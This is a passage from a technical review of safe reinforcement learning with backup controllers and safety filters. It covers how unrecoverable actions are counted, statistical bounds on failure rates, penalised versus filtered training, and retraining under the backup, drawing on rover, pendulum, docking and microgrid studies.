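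### The test, the backup and the starting states

The number of unrecoverable actions counted depends partly on the test used to detect them. Suppose the rover drives at top speed down the middle of a long corridor 1.1 metres wide, with 0.45 metres of clearance on each side. A test that simulates one step requires 0.41 metres of clearance and flags no actions. The cruder test, which shrinks the certified region by the largest possible movement, requires 0.49 metres and flags an action at every step, even though the network behaves identically. The three filters that Kim and colleagues compared in the hallway also intervened at very different rates, although the controller and the backup were the same.

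A different backup also changes the count. If the rover's backup could swerve, the network would appear safer without having learned anything. Researchers who compare networks therefore need to classify every network's actions with the same test and backup.

How often a controller reaches the states where it fails depends on where its runs start. Suppose a network fails in half of its runs from the most crowded tenth of an obstacle field and in 1 percent of runs from anywhere else. If starting points are spread evenly over the field, the failure rate is 5.9 percent. If half of them are in the crowded part, the rate rises to 25.5 percent. Concentrating on difficult starts is a sensible way to find failures quickly, but the resulting rate is not the one to expect in use.

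Other test conditions matter just as much. One of the safest controllers that GS and colleagues tested, a navigation policy trained with a constrained version of TRPO, failed in 2.9 percent of runs under perfect conditions. It failed in 68 percent when random noise was added, scaled to a tenth of the range of each sensor reading and command. Phan and colleagues tested their rover in the same obstacle field where they had trained it, so the results cover new starting positions in a familiar place. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) also draws its driving tests from the pool of scenarios used for training, and labels the results accordingly.

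*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same problem for tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task. Evaluators place the agent in prepared states and record whether it succeeds at the next step. The results apply to real use only if the agent is no more likely to succeed at that step there than in the prepared states, whatever has happened beforehand. The paper calls this the transport assumption, and the test does not check it.

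Unequal conditions can make one method look better than another when it isn't. Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published comparisons of safe and ordinary reinforcement learning from the original code. They found comparisons in which the safe method started from easier states, the ordinary method had to learn to continue after a crash, or researchers had tuned only the new method. Once they corrected for these differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

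### When nothing goes wrong

The retrained pendulum and pancreas controllers of Phan and colleagues each completed 1,000 runs without an unrecoverable action. This does not show that the probability of one is zero. If a run fails with probability p, the probability that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would still occur 5 percent of the time:

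(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For N = 1,000, this gives 0.30 percent, so the controllers might still fail in about one run in 330. A convenient approximation is 3/N, known as the rule of three. Demonstrating a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

GS and colleagues use the general form of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also works when some runs fail. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the 95 percent bound from 0.30 to 0.47 percent. For one controller with no safety failures in 10,000 runs, they report a bound of 0.04 percent at 90 percent confidence. They raised this bound from about 0.02 percent because they tested each controller under nine noise settings and wanted all nine bounds to hold simultaneously.

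The calculation requires independent runs, and GS and colleagues draw new starting states and new noise for each one. Single steps are not independent, because a pole that is upright now will almost certainly be upright a fiftieth of a second later. Treating 1,000 runs of 500 steps as half a million separate trials would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. A thousand clean runs from different starting positions in the same obstacle field still count as only one trial of a field.

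Even at a failure rate of 0.3 percent per run, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is about 95 percent. With a working backup, each failure causes a switch instead of an accident, so the rate predicts how often the backup will take over. The bound applies only to the network that was tested. If the controller continues to learn after the test, its earlier runs no longer count as trials of the changed controller.

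### Runs and trainings

A thousand test runs can measure one network precisely, but they cannot show what would happen if somebody repeated the training with a different seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and exploration noise. This may not matter to a manufacturer that will install one particular network. But a paper that recommends a training method is making a claim about networks not yet trained, and each training run is only one trial of that claim.

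The zero-failure formula also applies to repeated trainings. If ten trainings all produce an acceptable controller, the 95 percent bound on the share of trainings that produce a bad one is 26 percent. After one successful training, the bound is 95 percent, which is practically uninformative. Phan and colleagues report no repeated trainings, and GS and colleagues trained each of their policies with a single seed. Their narrow bounds are valid for those networks but are not evidence that one algorithm is safer than another.

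In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained the algorithms in their safe reinforcement learning benchmark with 20 seeds on eight tasks and calculated how the 95 percent confidence interval of the final score narrowed as seeds were added. With two seeds, the interval extended about 90 percent of the mean in either direction. This fell to 40 percent with three seeds and 22 percent with five, after which more seeds helped little. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty because the first few training runs happened to agree, so a narrow interval from three seeds can be luck.

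Comparisons are less reliable than single scores. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that comparing average scores from five runs per task on a set of Atari games produced a false positive more than half the time. Even repeating a training run with identical settings can give a substantially different result, as happened in the racing task of *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*.

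Published error ranges often do not show which kind of variation they cover. Hamilton and colleagues give the 34 percent docking rate as 0.34 ± 0.47 and cite the increased spread as evidence that the ten trained controllers differed from one another. But any set of yes-or-no outcomes with an average of 0.34 has a standard deviation of √(0.34 × 0.66) = 0.47. The figure would be the same whether every controller docked in about a third of its runs or about a third of the controllers always docked and the others never did. Separate rates for the ten controllers would distinguish these cases. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which uses eight seeds, states that its intervals cover variation between test runs but not between trainings.

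### What a paper should report

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, recommends reporting at least task success, constraint violations and their severity, efficiency, variation between seeds, the number of seeds, and the range of settings tried during tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends keeping learning curves separate from final tests and reporting the worst cases as well as the average. For example, if 5 runs in 1,000 exceed a voltage limit by 2 volts each, the average excess across all runs is 0.01 volts, which looks negligible, but the average over the worst 1 percent of runs is 1 volt.

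*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a good example. It trains each method with ten seeds, uses ten-run tests to select one saved version of each network, and then tests that version in 1,000 runs. The results include the share of completely safe runs, the largest violation, and the safety rate of the worst of the ten networks. This last figure is useful because an average over all 10,000 runs could hide one bad network among nine good ones.

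For a controller with a backup, these recommendations need some additions. A paper should report:

- the switching condition, the backup, the model and the time step used to classify actions, with the same classification for every controller compared;
- the rule that ends a run, and how the starting states, surroundings and noise were chosen;
- results for the learned controller alone and with its backup, including the raw numbers of runs, steps, unrecoverable actions, violations and completed tasks, from which readers can calculate other rates;
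- the number of switches, the time under the backup and the share of switches that a simulation without the backup shows to have been unnecessary;
- an upper bound wherever a count is zero, and the size of any violations that did occur;
- the results of each training separately, and whether the network was still learning during the test.

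## Learning from blocked actions during training

A backup controller can keep the plant safe while the network is still learning, but it also changes the network's training data. When the decision module blocks a command, the plant receives a different command from the one the network produced, and the training program needs a rule for what to record.

### Four ways to record a block

Suppose the network proposes action a in state s. The decision module blocks it and applies the backup's command b instead, which earns reward r and takes the plant to state s′. Let p be a penalty, a negative number. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists four options:

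| What the learner is told | Sample (state, action, reward, next state) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the block | (s, a, r, s′) |
| Its own action, with a penalty | (s, a, r + p, s′) |
| Only the replacement | (s, b, r, s′) |
| Both | (s, a, r + p, s′) and (s, b, r, s′) |

When the safety switch replaces an action, filtered training stores only the replacement, while penalised training stores the network's own action with a bad reward. Filtered training has the advantage of crediting the reward to the action that produced it, but the learner receives no information about the blocked action.

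DDPG shifts the policy towards the actions that its value estimate, Q(s, a), rates highest. Normally, if Q rates a bad action too highly, the policy tries it, the result is poor and the estimate falls. In filtered training, Q extrapolates the value of blocked actions from the permitted ones. If that estimate is too high, the network proposes the action, the decision module blocks it, and the buffer receives another sample of b. Nothing corrects the estimate, so the network may keep proposing the same action.

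On-policy methods have a different problem. They assume that the policy chose the recorded action, and they make that action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. For a policy that draws actions from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each update moves μ in proportion to

A · (b − μ)/σ²

where A measures how much better than expected the outcome was. Suppose the network's average proposal is 4 volts and the backup applies −2. If the outcome is better than expected, μ moves towards −2. If it is worse, μ moves away from −2, to even higher voltages, although nobody has tested what those voltages would do.

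If the training sample leaves out the block, it records that proposing a leads to s′, which is true as long as the backup is there. The learner then has no reason to prefer a safe proposal to a dangerous one that the backup will replace with an equally good command.

### The pendulum comparison

Phan and colleagues compared filtered and penalised training on their pendulum. In filtered training, the backup's command replaced the blocked one and the run continued. In penalised training, the program stored the blocked command with its penalty and ended the run safely, without using the backup's commands as samples. They trained four controllers, one for each combination of training method and algorithm (TRPO or DDPG), for a million steps each. They then tested all four without the backup from the same 1,000 random starting states. The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it.

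| | TRPO, filtered | TRPO, penalised | DDPG, filtered | DDPG, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable action | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Average return | 112.53 | 4,603.97 | 61.52 | 4,596.04 |
| Average length, in steps | 15.15 | 500 | 14.56 | 500 |
| Reward per step | 7.4 | 9.2 | 4.2 | 9.2 |

The difference is very large and appears with both algorithms, but its cause is less clear. The paper describes a large negative reward, but its appendix lists the pendulum's reward for a blocked command as zero. Other rewards are at most 10 and practically never negative within the safety limits, so the learner loses at most 10 points from the zero itself. It loses far more because the run ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, a controller that earns 9.2 points per step can expect about 900 points from a long run, and it loses almost all of them when a command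 is blocked.

This loss never occurred in filtered training. The two methods therefore differ in which action they record, what reward it gets and whether a block ends the run, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. They also differ in the number of starting states, because filtered training began a new run only every 500 steps, or about 2,000 times, while penalised training began one after every blocked command. A fairer test would end the run after a block in both methods or in neither.

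Filtered training may also be slower. Even with penalised DDPG, the controller that Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained still failed in 976 of 1,000 runs after half a million steps. Each result comes from a single training run.

A second experiment replaced blocked commands with random recoverable ones instead of the backup's. The filtered controllers again failed in all 1,000 runs. For the TRPO controller, the paper reports an average return of 183.36 and an average run length of 1.93 steps, which cannot both be right. At no more than 10 points per step, the average return cannot exceed 19.3. A misplaced decimal point in either number would explain this, but the paper doesn't confirm it.

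The error affects the headline claim that penalised training improves the return 25- to 775-fold, because both ends of that range come from this experiment. The lower figure is 4,603.97 divided by the impossible 183.36. The version that Phan and colleagues published in 2020 repeats the numbers and the claim but omits the appendix with the reward rule, so its readers cannot spot the error. In the table above, the return improves 41-fold for TRPO and 75-fold for DDPG. Most of the improvement comes from longer runs, as the reward per step rose only 1.2-fold and 2.2-fold.

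### What 880 controllers showed

Hamilton and colleagues tested the same choice on a much larger scale. They trained 880 controllers, covering 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training method with ten seeds each. The tasks were a pendulum and spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions, and the algorithms were PPO, which is on-policy, and SAC, which is off-policy. They used five training methods:

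- no filter and no penalty;
- no filter, but a penalty for breaking a safety limit;
- a filter, with nothing in the sample about its interventions;
- a filter, with a penalty for each intervention;
- a filter, with only the replacement in the sample.

They left a sixth method, based on the Neural Simplex Architecture, for future work. It would store both the backup's command and the blocked one, with an estimate of what the blocked one would have done. This differs slightly from the original design, in which Phan and colleagues never use the backup's commands as samples.

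Filtered training failed badly with PPO. On the pendulum, the controllers stayed within the limit for an average of 65 of 200 steps when run without the filter. In both docking tasks, they never docked without the filter and docked in at most 3 percent of runs with it. The filter's corrections averaged between 5 and 19 in size, although the permitted thrust in each direction is between −1 and 1. The networks' proposed actions had apparently drifted far outside that range, as one would expect if the training samples never included the results of those actions.

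However, filtered training with SAC worked on the pendulum. The controllers completed every test run without the filter and received almost the maximum return. This conflicts with Phan and colleagues' result for DDPG, which is also off-policy, but Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum task was easier. The pole could lean up to 1 radian (57 degrees) instead of 15 degrees. Even the controllers trained with no filter and no penalty stayed within that limit, so the task is too easy to show that penalties are necessary.

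The two studies therefore agree that filtered training works poorly with on-policy methods, but disagree about off-policy ones. They also agree that a learner benefits from a bad reward for its own unsafe action, but their penalties work differently. Most of the effect of Phan and colleagues' penalty comes from ending the run. This would have taught PPO nothing in Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum task, where the discount factor was 0 and only the immediate reward counted.

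Hamilton and colleagues criticize earlier papers for unequal comparisons, and their criticism also partly applies to Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment. The experiment tested both methods on the same states, but only the filtered learner had to keep learning in the states that followed a blocked command. Hamilton and colleagues also call for at least five seeds, and warn that authors who report a single training run can choose the best-looking one.

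### Dependence on the filter

A controller depends on its filter if it performs well only when the filter is on. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers sometimes depend on their filters, more often with PPO than with SAC, and less often if training penalizes the learner each time the filter intervenes.

Controllers depended most on filters that change a command as little as possible. PPO controllers trained with these filters and no penalty docked in 96 percent of two-dimensional runs with the filter on, but in only about 20 percent with it off. Those trained with a penalty docked in about 94 percent with the filter on and 78 percent with it off.

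The next table shows the results for PPO with a penalty. "Explicit" filters test the state against a region defined in advance, and "implicit" ones simulate the backup. Violations are the average number of steps per run on which the controller broke a safety limit with the filter off.

| Filter in training | 2D docking, filter on / off | 2D violations | 3D docking, filter on / off | 3D violations |
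|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 88% / 89% | 1.2 | 94% / 93% | 1.0 |
| Implicit switching | 73% / 46% | 147.6 | 89% / 92% | 1.2 |
| Explicit minimal change | 93% / 80% | 152.8 | 89% / 89% | 6.0 |
| Implicit minimal change | 95% / 77% | 156.4 | 3% / 0% | 77.6 |

A controller can depend on the filter even when its success rate barely drops without it. PPO controllers trained with explicit switching but no penalty docked in 85 percent of two-dimensional runs with the filter and 83 percent without it. Without the filter, however, they broke the speed limit on 155 steps of an average 230-step run.

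Hamilton and colleagues recommend explicit switching. They argue that a switching filter intervenes only at the last moment, so the learner can explore more freely and collect more varied samples. The results fit this explanation, but two details weaken it.

The implicit minimal-change filter in three dimensions seems to have been faulty. It intervened on almost every step, and controllers trained without any filter docked in 80 percent of runs when operating without one but in only 3 percent with this filter on. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about how such filters affect learning.

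Some of the other filters apparently failed to enforce the speed limit. With explicit switching on, the unpenalised controllers in two dimensions averaged a return of −22.5, even though most runs docked successfully. Only the charge for excess speed is large enough to explain that loss. The paper lists this charge under its punishment configurations without saying whether it applied to penalised training with a filter. If it did, controllers would have learned more about the speed limit from a filter that sometimes failed to enforce it than from one that always did. This would fit the results for switching filters, because implicit switching in two dimensions was the only one that produced dependence and the only one that showed no sign of failing to enforce the limit.

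### Penalties against safe exploration

The same results allow a comparison of two ways to teach safety. Designers can penalise bad behaviour so that the learner finds out which behaviour is bad, or use a filter to prevent that behaviour during training. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that penalties matter more, and the violation counts strongly support this conclusion.

In two-dimensional docking, PPO controllers trained with neither a filter nor a penalty broke a safety limit on 126 to 144 steps per run. Training with only a penalty reduced this to about one step. Controllers trained with only a filter broke a limit on 115 to 155 steps once the filter was off.

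The success rates are noisier. Hamilton and colleagues reported results for training without a filter separately for each of the four filter types, although the filter played no part in that training. The four sets of controllers trained this way with a penalty docked in 68, 69, 76 and 93 percent of runs without a filter. Nothing in the description explains this 25-point spread, so averages over ten trainings can apparently differ by that much under the same method. The smaller differences in success between penalised training with and without a filter therefore mean little.

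A learner trained with penalties but no filter must break the limits to discover them. This is harmless in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a real machine. When it is unacceptable, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using both a filter and a penalty.

They also conclude that PPO benefits more than SAC from training with a filter. They suggest that PPO relies more on its current policy's behaviour, so guiding it towards safe actions helps, while SAC explores untried actions, which a filter blocks. The docking results are weak evidence for this, because SAC never docked in more than 6 percent of two-dimensional runs, whatever the training method. They note that the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind.

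### How large a penalty?

If the penalty for triggering the filter is too small, a controller can keep relying on the filter and still gain reward. In the docking tasks, each intervention reduced the learner's reward by 0.001 points, while each metre of progress towards the target added 0.0125. Eight centimetres of progress therefore offset one intervention, so a controller moving quickly towards the target could trigger many of them and still come out ahead. The penalty for exceeding the speed limit was at least 0.1 points per step, equivalent to 8 metres of progress. This hundredfold difference may explain some of the dependence in the table. Hamilton and colleagues did not vary the penalty and left its effect for future work.

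A penalty that is too large can make the controller over-cautious. Suppose Phan and colleagues' rover can reach its target through a narrow gap or by a detour of 50 extra steps at an average distance of 3 metres. The rover loses 61 points per step at that distance, or 3,050 over the detour. If the penalty for an unrecoverable action is 20,000 points, the gap is worth trying when the risk of such an action is below about 15 percent, ignoring discounting and whatever happens after a block. With a penalty of 200,000, the risk would have to be below about 1.5 percent.

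Exploration noise makes this worse. A rover whose commands are randomly disturbed will trigger the penalty more often in a narrow gap than the finished controller would. If the penalty is large, the network may learn to avoid gaps it could safely use once the noise is off.

Any penalty also trains the network to avoid safe states that the switching test rejects. On the pendulum, the backup could still right a motionless pole at 12 degrees, but penalised training discourages commands that lead there as strongly as dangerous ones. If engineers later enlarge the pendulum's certified region, the network will still avoid those states until it is retrained.

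The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. When the rover is at top speed 0.44 metres from an obstacle, it must brake at about 0.97 metres per second squared to remain recoverable. A minimal-change filter converts both a proposal to brake at 0.9 and a proposal not to brake at all into braking at 0.97. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). Because both proposals have the same result, the learner cannot tell that the first was nearly right.

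A penalty proportional to the size of the correction is 0.07 units for the first proposal and 0.97 for the second, so every improvement in the proposal reduces the penalty. A constant penalty does not help here because it is the same for both proposals. According to Markgraf and colleagues, earlier work found that controllers trained with proportional penalties often outperform those trained with constant penalties or none, and experiments on a real quadrotor confirmed this.

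### Training through the filter

With penalties, the learner gets information about the filter indirectly, through the reward. If the filter's output changes smoothly with the proposal, the training program can instead treat the filter as the last layer of the network. It calculates how a change to the proposal would change the executed command, and uses this when it updates the network.

Markgraf and colleagues compare differentiating through the filter with treating it as part of the environment. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable performance is the same, so the two approaches differ in how easily the learner reaches it. Action aliasing does more harm when differentiating through the filter. Suppose the rover's filter limits acceleration towards a wall but not sideways. A small change in the proposed forward acceleration then has no effect on the executed command,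 so the derivative is zero and the network receives no signal to stop pushing towards the wall, though it can still learn to steer sideways. When the filter is part of the environment, the value estimate smooths over such flat regions and may still provide a useful direction. In their experiments, the basic form of training through the filter did worse, but it matched or outperformed the alternative in a range of tasks once the training objective included a suitable penalty.

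A pure Simplex switch does not suit this method. The backup's command does not depend on the network's proposal, so after a switch the derivative of the command with respect to the proposal is zero in every direction. Recent designs therefore use backup control barrier functions, which pick the safe command closest to the proposal.

Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, do this for a four-legged robot that finds its way around obstacles. The backup brings the robot to rest. At each step, the filter predicts this stopping manoeuvre at 20 future moments and checks the distance to the obstacle points detected by 120 laser beams, which gives 2,400 conditions. It combines these and a few others into a single safety margin, so that it can calculate the correction with one formula:

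u_safe = u + g · max(0, −m)/‖g‖²

Here u is the proposal, m is the amount by which it satisfies the safety condition, and g is the direction in which changing u increases m fastest. In the actual system, u is an auxiliary input that the robot's velocity command follows with a short lag. The filter leaves u unchanged if m is positive and moves it along g just far enough to satisfy the condition if m is negative.

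SAFTER trains with SAC and stores only the executed command, as filtered training does. During the policy update, it also passes every proposal through the filter before estimating its value. This avoids the main weakness of filtered training, because the policy never relies on guesses about the value of commands that the filter would block.

To find out whether the derivative matters, Cinun and Hu trained a version with the same filter but computed its updates as if the filter left commands unchanged. Success fell from 99 to 90 percent on the easiest of three sets of unfamiliar obstacles, from 89 to 42 percent on the next and from 61 to 6 percent on the hardest. The derivative of the formula suggests that the simplified version did worse because it kept adjusting the part of the proposal along g for results that part could not produce. Changing that part has no effect when the filter intervenes,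 so the correct derivative removes it.

The same experiment gives reason to doubt the value of penalizing corrections. Without the penalty, success fell slightly on the easiest obstacles, from 99 to 96 percent, but rose from 89 to 94 percent and from 61 to 76 percent on the harder ones. The penalty may teach a robot to manage without the filter in familiar surroundings but to use it too little in new ones. The reported error ranges cover variation between test runs of the same trained networks, so repeating the training might give different results.

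The controller did not depend much on its filter. On the training maps, it succeeded in 95 percent of runs with the filter off and nearly 100 percent with it on. Even with the filter on, 39 percent of runs on the hardest obstacles ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall. The safety theorem assumes a simplified model of the robot's position and heading and a filter that acts continuously, but the controller acts in steps and the simulated robot has legs. A closely related filter that solves its optimisation problem numerically did slightly better on the hardest obstacles, succeeding in 67 percent of runs compared with 61 percent.

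### Learning the backup as well

A better backup controller gives the learner more freedom, so *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* trains the backup first. In this backup, a simple linear controller provably keeps the plant in a small region around a resting point. A neural network learns to bring the plant into that region within a fixed time, from as many states as possible, without breaking a limit on the way. The paper then freezes the backup and trains the main policy through a differentiable filter built on it.

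As in model predictive shielding, the learned part of the backup needs no proof, provided that the plant's equations are exact and every run starts in a state the backup can handle. The paper proves that the best policy in the second phase is the best one this backup can certify. A policy that the backup cannot certify might earn more reward and still be safe, but the filter would not allow it. On a simulated lane-keeping vehicle and a quadrotor with ten state variables, the method was safe in every test and outperformed all the alternatives tried.

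*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) aims to prevent violations even while the backup itself is learning. It starts with several hand-designed backups, each with a known safe region. The neural backup acts outside these regions and blends smoothly into a hand-designed backup as the plant approaches that backup's region. Early in training, when the network is unreliable, the system relies on the hand-designed backups for safety. As the network improves, the system can recover from more states.

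Training the backup and the main policy at the same time would complicate penalised training. An action that was unrecoverable with an earlier version of the backup may be recoverable with the current version, but the replay buffer would still contain it with its old penalty. Freezing the backup before the main policy starts to learn avoids this problem.

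## Retraining while the backup is in control

Engineers usually finish training a controller before they put it into service. The Neural Simplex Architecture continues training it afterwards, while the backup is in control. Newer designs do the same on physical robots, but they let the network learn from the backup's commands, which the original design never does.

### The Neural Simplex loop

Phan and colleagues' procedure works as follows:

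1. The network proposes an action for which the switching condition is true. The decision module blocks it and hands control to the backup.
2. The network keeps running in shadow mode. At every time step it receives the plant's real state and proposes an action, which the plant never executes.
3. A model simulates this action for one time step and predicts the state that would follow.
4. The training program calculates the reward and stores the state, the proposed action, the reward and the predicted next state in the replay buffer.
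5. The learning algorithm, DDPG, updates the network once, using samples from the buffer.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the hand-back condition is true. The updated network then takes over.

The blocked action from step 1 goes into the buffer too. The reward rule is that of penalised training:

r(s, a, s′) = r_unrecov, if the switching condition is true for action a in state s

r(s, a, s′) = r_perf(s, a, s′), otherwise

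Here r_unrecov is a negative number, −20,000 for the rover, and r_perf is the ordinary reward for doing the task well.

Suppose the rover is again driving at top speed 0.44 metres from an obstacle, and the network outputs a command to keep going. The simulation predicts a clearance of 0.36 metres, so the decision module blocks the command and the program stores it with the penalty. The real rover brakes instead, and is then 0.368 metres from the obstacle, moving at 0.64 metres per second. If the network now outputs a command to hold that speed, the simulation predicts a clearance of 0.304 metres, less than the 0.338 required, and the program stores a second penalised sample. In penalised training, a run ends at the first blocked command, so it produces only one penalised sample.

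The two samples are disconnected, because the first ends at a predicted 0.36 metres and the second begins at an actual 0.368. DDPG can learn from such samples, whereas an on-policy method could not, which is one reason Phan and colleagues chose it.

The program updates the network only while the backup is in control, so the network does not change while it is in control. The hand-back test that simulates the network for ten steps therefore simulates the same version that takes over.

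### Old samples, noise and constant recording

Phan and colleagues tried several variants of the loop, including starting retraining with an empty buffer or with the samples from the initial training. They found that keeping the old samples makes the policy change more steadily, because new samples replace them only gradually. Keeping them also lets updates begin without waiting for the buffer to fill.

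Adding random noise to the network's proposals gives more varied samples, and in shadow mode it is harmless because the plant does not execute the noisy command. Phan and colleagues never add noise when the network is in control, since that would degrade its performance.

Phan and colleagues also compared recording the network's actions only while the backup was in control with recording them at every time step. Recording at every step worked better, again because the samples are more varied. Updates still happen only while the backup is in control. The paper gives no figures for these comparisons, so the size of each benefit is unknown.

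### The rover results

Phan and colleagues ran the rover 10,000 times with both controllers. The backup drove for 70,974 steps in total, and the network received one update for each. They then tested the network at several stages, without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting positions. For comparison, they continued training the initial network in the ordinary way.

| Further training | Unrecoverable action | Timed out | Reached target | Average return |
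|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 | −9,137 |
| 20,000 updates under the backup | 79 | 49 | 872 | −9,969 |
| 50,000 updates under the backup | 43 | 50 | 907 | −5,315 |
| 71,000 updates under the backup | 8 | 22 | 970 | −684 |
| 71,000 ordinary updates | 108 | 224 | 668 | −12,448 |
| 1 million ordinary updates | 108 | 78 | 814 | −9,485 |
| 3 million ordinary updates | 78 | 43 | 879 | −3,320 |

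The number of switches is consistent with this improvement. If the network had kept failing in 10 percent of runs, about 1,000 of the 10,000 runs would have included a switch, but only 456 did.

The average return got worse at first, even though unrecoverable actions became rarer, possibly because the rover was further from the target on average. If the returns are plain sums of rewards, subtracting the target bonuses and the penalties leaves the reward lost to time and distance. This loss implies an average distance from the target of about 5.6 metres before retraining and 6.0 metres after 20,000 updates. The average starting position is only 3.8 metres away, so in some runs the rover had probably left the obstacle field and kept going. At top speed it can travel 40 metres before the run times out, and it loses reward for its distance from the target at every step. Timeouts rose from 35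 to 49 at this stage, and a few with very large losses could outweigh the 21 penalties avoided. By the end of retraining, the implied average distance had fallen to 3.4 metres.

Ordinary training did much worse. After three million further updates, 78 runs still contained an unrecoverable action, compared with 8 after 71,000 updates under the backup. Random variation between test runs cannot plausibly explain this gap, since 8 failures in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.3 to 1.6 percent. Luck in training is harder to rule out. Timeouts jumped from 35 to 224 after 71,000 ordinary updates, which shows how much a network can fluctuate, so any single version may be unusually good or bad. However, the steady fall in failures from 100 to 79, 43 and 8 is unlikely to be luck.

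Counting updates also exaggerates the advantage. The program recorded a sample at every step of all 10,000 runs. If those runs were about as long as the test runs, they supplied roughly 1.5 million new samples, enough to replace the whole million-sample buffer. The retrained network therefore had far more new experience than the figure of 71,000 updates suggests. Retraining still made better use of experience than ordinary training, which left 108 failures after a million steps, but its advantage was smaller than the fortyfold difference in updates.

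### Why samples near the boundary may be worth more

Phan and colleagues attribute the result to where the samples come from. Shadow mode collects more unrecoverable actions, and retraining concentrates on states near the switching boundary and the plant's current state. Ordinary training repeatedly restarts from random positions, most of which pose no difficulty.

This is plausible because the reward drops sharply where actions become unrecoverable. When the rover is travelling at top speed and is 0.44 metres from an obstacle, braking at 1.0 metres per second squared keeps it recoverable and braking at 0.9 does not. The rewards for these two commands differ by about 20,000 points. A neural network that interpolates between distant samples will blur this drop. It needs samples close to the drop on both sides to locate it, and ordinary training supplies few of them. At the initial controller's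 rate of 7.2 unrecoverable actions per 10,000 steps, 71,000 steps would yield about 50 such actions, plus any that exploration noise caused.

The experiment does not establish this explanation, because the two kinds of training also differed in the number of new samples per update. A fairer test would use the same number of samples and updates for both, and start some of the ordinary runs right beside obstacles.

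Because the obstacle field never changed, the network may have learned to handle that field's trouble spots rather than to avoid obstacles better in general. That would be enough for a rover that always works in the same warehouse. Phan and colleagues report that the initial network performs fairly well in random new fields, though it sometimes overshoots the target. They give no figures for this and do not say how the retrained network performs in new fields. They also report only one retraining of one network.

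### Should the network learn from the backup's commands?

Phan and colleagues argue against training on the backup's commands because, in supervised learning, a network learns to reproduce the examples it is given. The network would therefore learn to imitate the backup, which exists for safety and performs worse.

Damare and colleagues compared shadow mode with another way of retraining their microgrid's network, which they call off-policy retraining. In off-policy retraining, each sample contains the backup's command and the state that actually followed. They found the benefits of the two methods comparable but do not report separate results for them. They preferred off-policy retraining because it needs no simulation and no model of the plant.

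The imitation argument is weaker for reinforcement learning than for supervised learning, because a sample of the backup's command records the reward it earned rather than marking it as the action to copy. The policy moves towards that command only if its estimated value is higher than that of the alternatives. The more serious objection is the one against filtered training, that the learner gets no data on what its own bad proposals would have done. Damare and colleagues avoid part of this problem by storing the action that triggered the switch, with a reward of −1,000. The learner then has data on its first mistake but not on those it would have made while the backup was in control.

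The backup's quality also affects how useful its commands are as training examples. The microgrid's droop controller provides useful examples because it pursues the same goal as the network, only more slowly. In the first configuration, it takes 102 milliseconds to bring the voltage close to its target, compared with 67.5 for the network. The rover's backup brakes, turns to a random safe heading and drives off, so the network can learn little from it about how to reach the target.

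Another advantage of recorded commands is that their outcomes come from the real plant, whereas a shadow-mode sample is only as accurate as the model that produced it. Damare and colleagues do not discuss this.

### Retraining in the microgrid

The trained network never triggered a switch in ordinary runs, so Damare and colleagues started it from the eight, six and five dangerous states that their attack search had found for the three configurations. They ran the network from the first state, retrained it while the backup was in control, ran the updated network from the next state, and so on. They then tested the final network on all the states.

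The hand-back rule requires m steps of clearance, so how long the backup stays in control and how much retraining the network gets both depend on m. The table gives the total number of steps under the backup.

| | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration 1 | 56 | 88 | 128 |
| Configuration 2 | 42 | 78 | 102 |
| Configuration 3 | 40 | 70 | 95 |
| Dangerous states left after retraining | some | none | none |

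Ordinary performance also improved slightly. In the first configuration, the average time to bring the voltage close to its target fell from 67.5 to 60.4 milliseconds. Retraining was nearly fast enough for continuous use, finishing on a laptop an average of 0.285 milliseconds after the hand-back condition became true, less than a tenth of a time step.

It is doubtful that the new samples caused these gains. Damare and colleagues keep samples from the initial training, which used a million, and draw random batches of 200. If the buffer held all million, even 128 updates would draw new samples fewer than two times in total, so the network would have learned almost entirely from old ones. This would explain why the two kinds of retraining seemed equally useful, and why performance improved in ordinary runs unrelated to the dangerous states. The explanation would be weaker if the buffer were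 smaller. A control experiment with the same number of updates but no new samples would settle the question.

### Backups that supply training samples

In two later designs, the main idea is that the network learns from the backup. Lui Sha, whose work on Simplex began in the 1990s, co-authored both papers. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) starts with a network trained in simulation and lets it continue learning on the real plant. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) allows the network to start from scratch. Both papers call the network the student and the backup the teacher. The backup, which comes from a physical model of the plant, keeps the plant safe and supplies examples of how to recover.

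In both designs, the switch depends on the plant's state, not on the proposed command. Cao and colleagues define the safe states with an ellipsoid like the pendulum's, sᵀPs ≤ 1. The backup takes over when sᵀPs reaches a lower threshold, 0.65 for their walking robot. It then stays in control for a fixed number of steps, ten for this robot, to bring the plant well inside the region and to collect enough samples.

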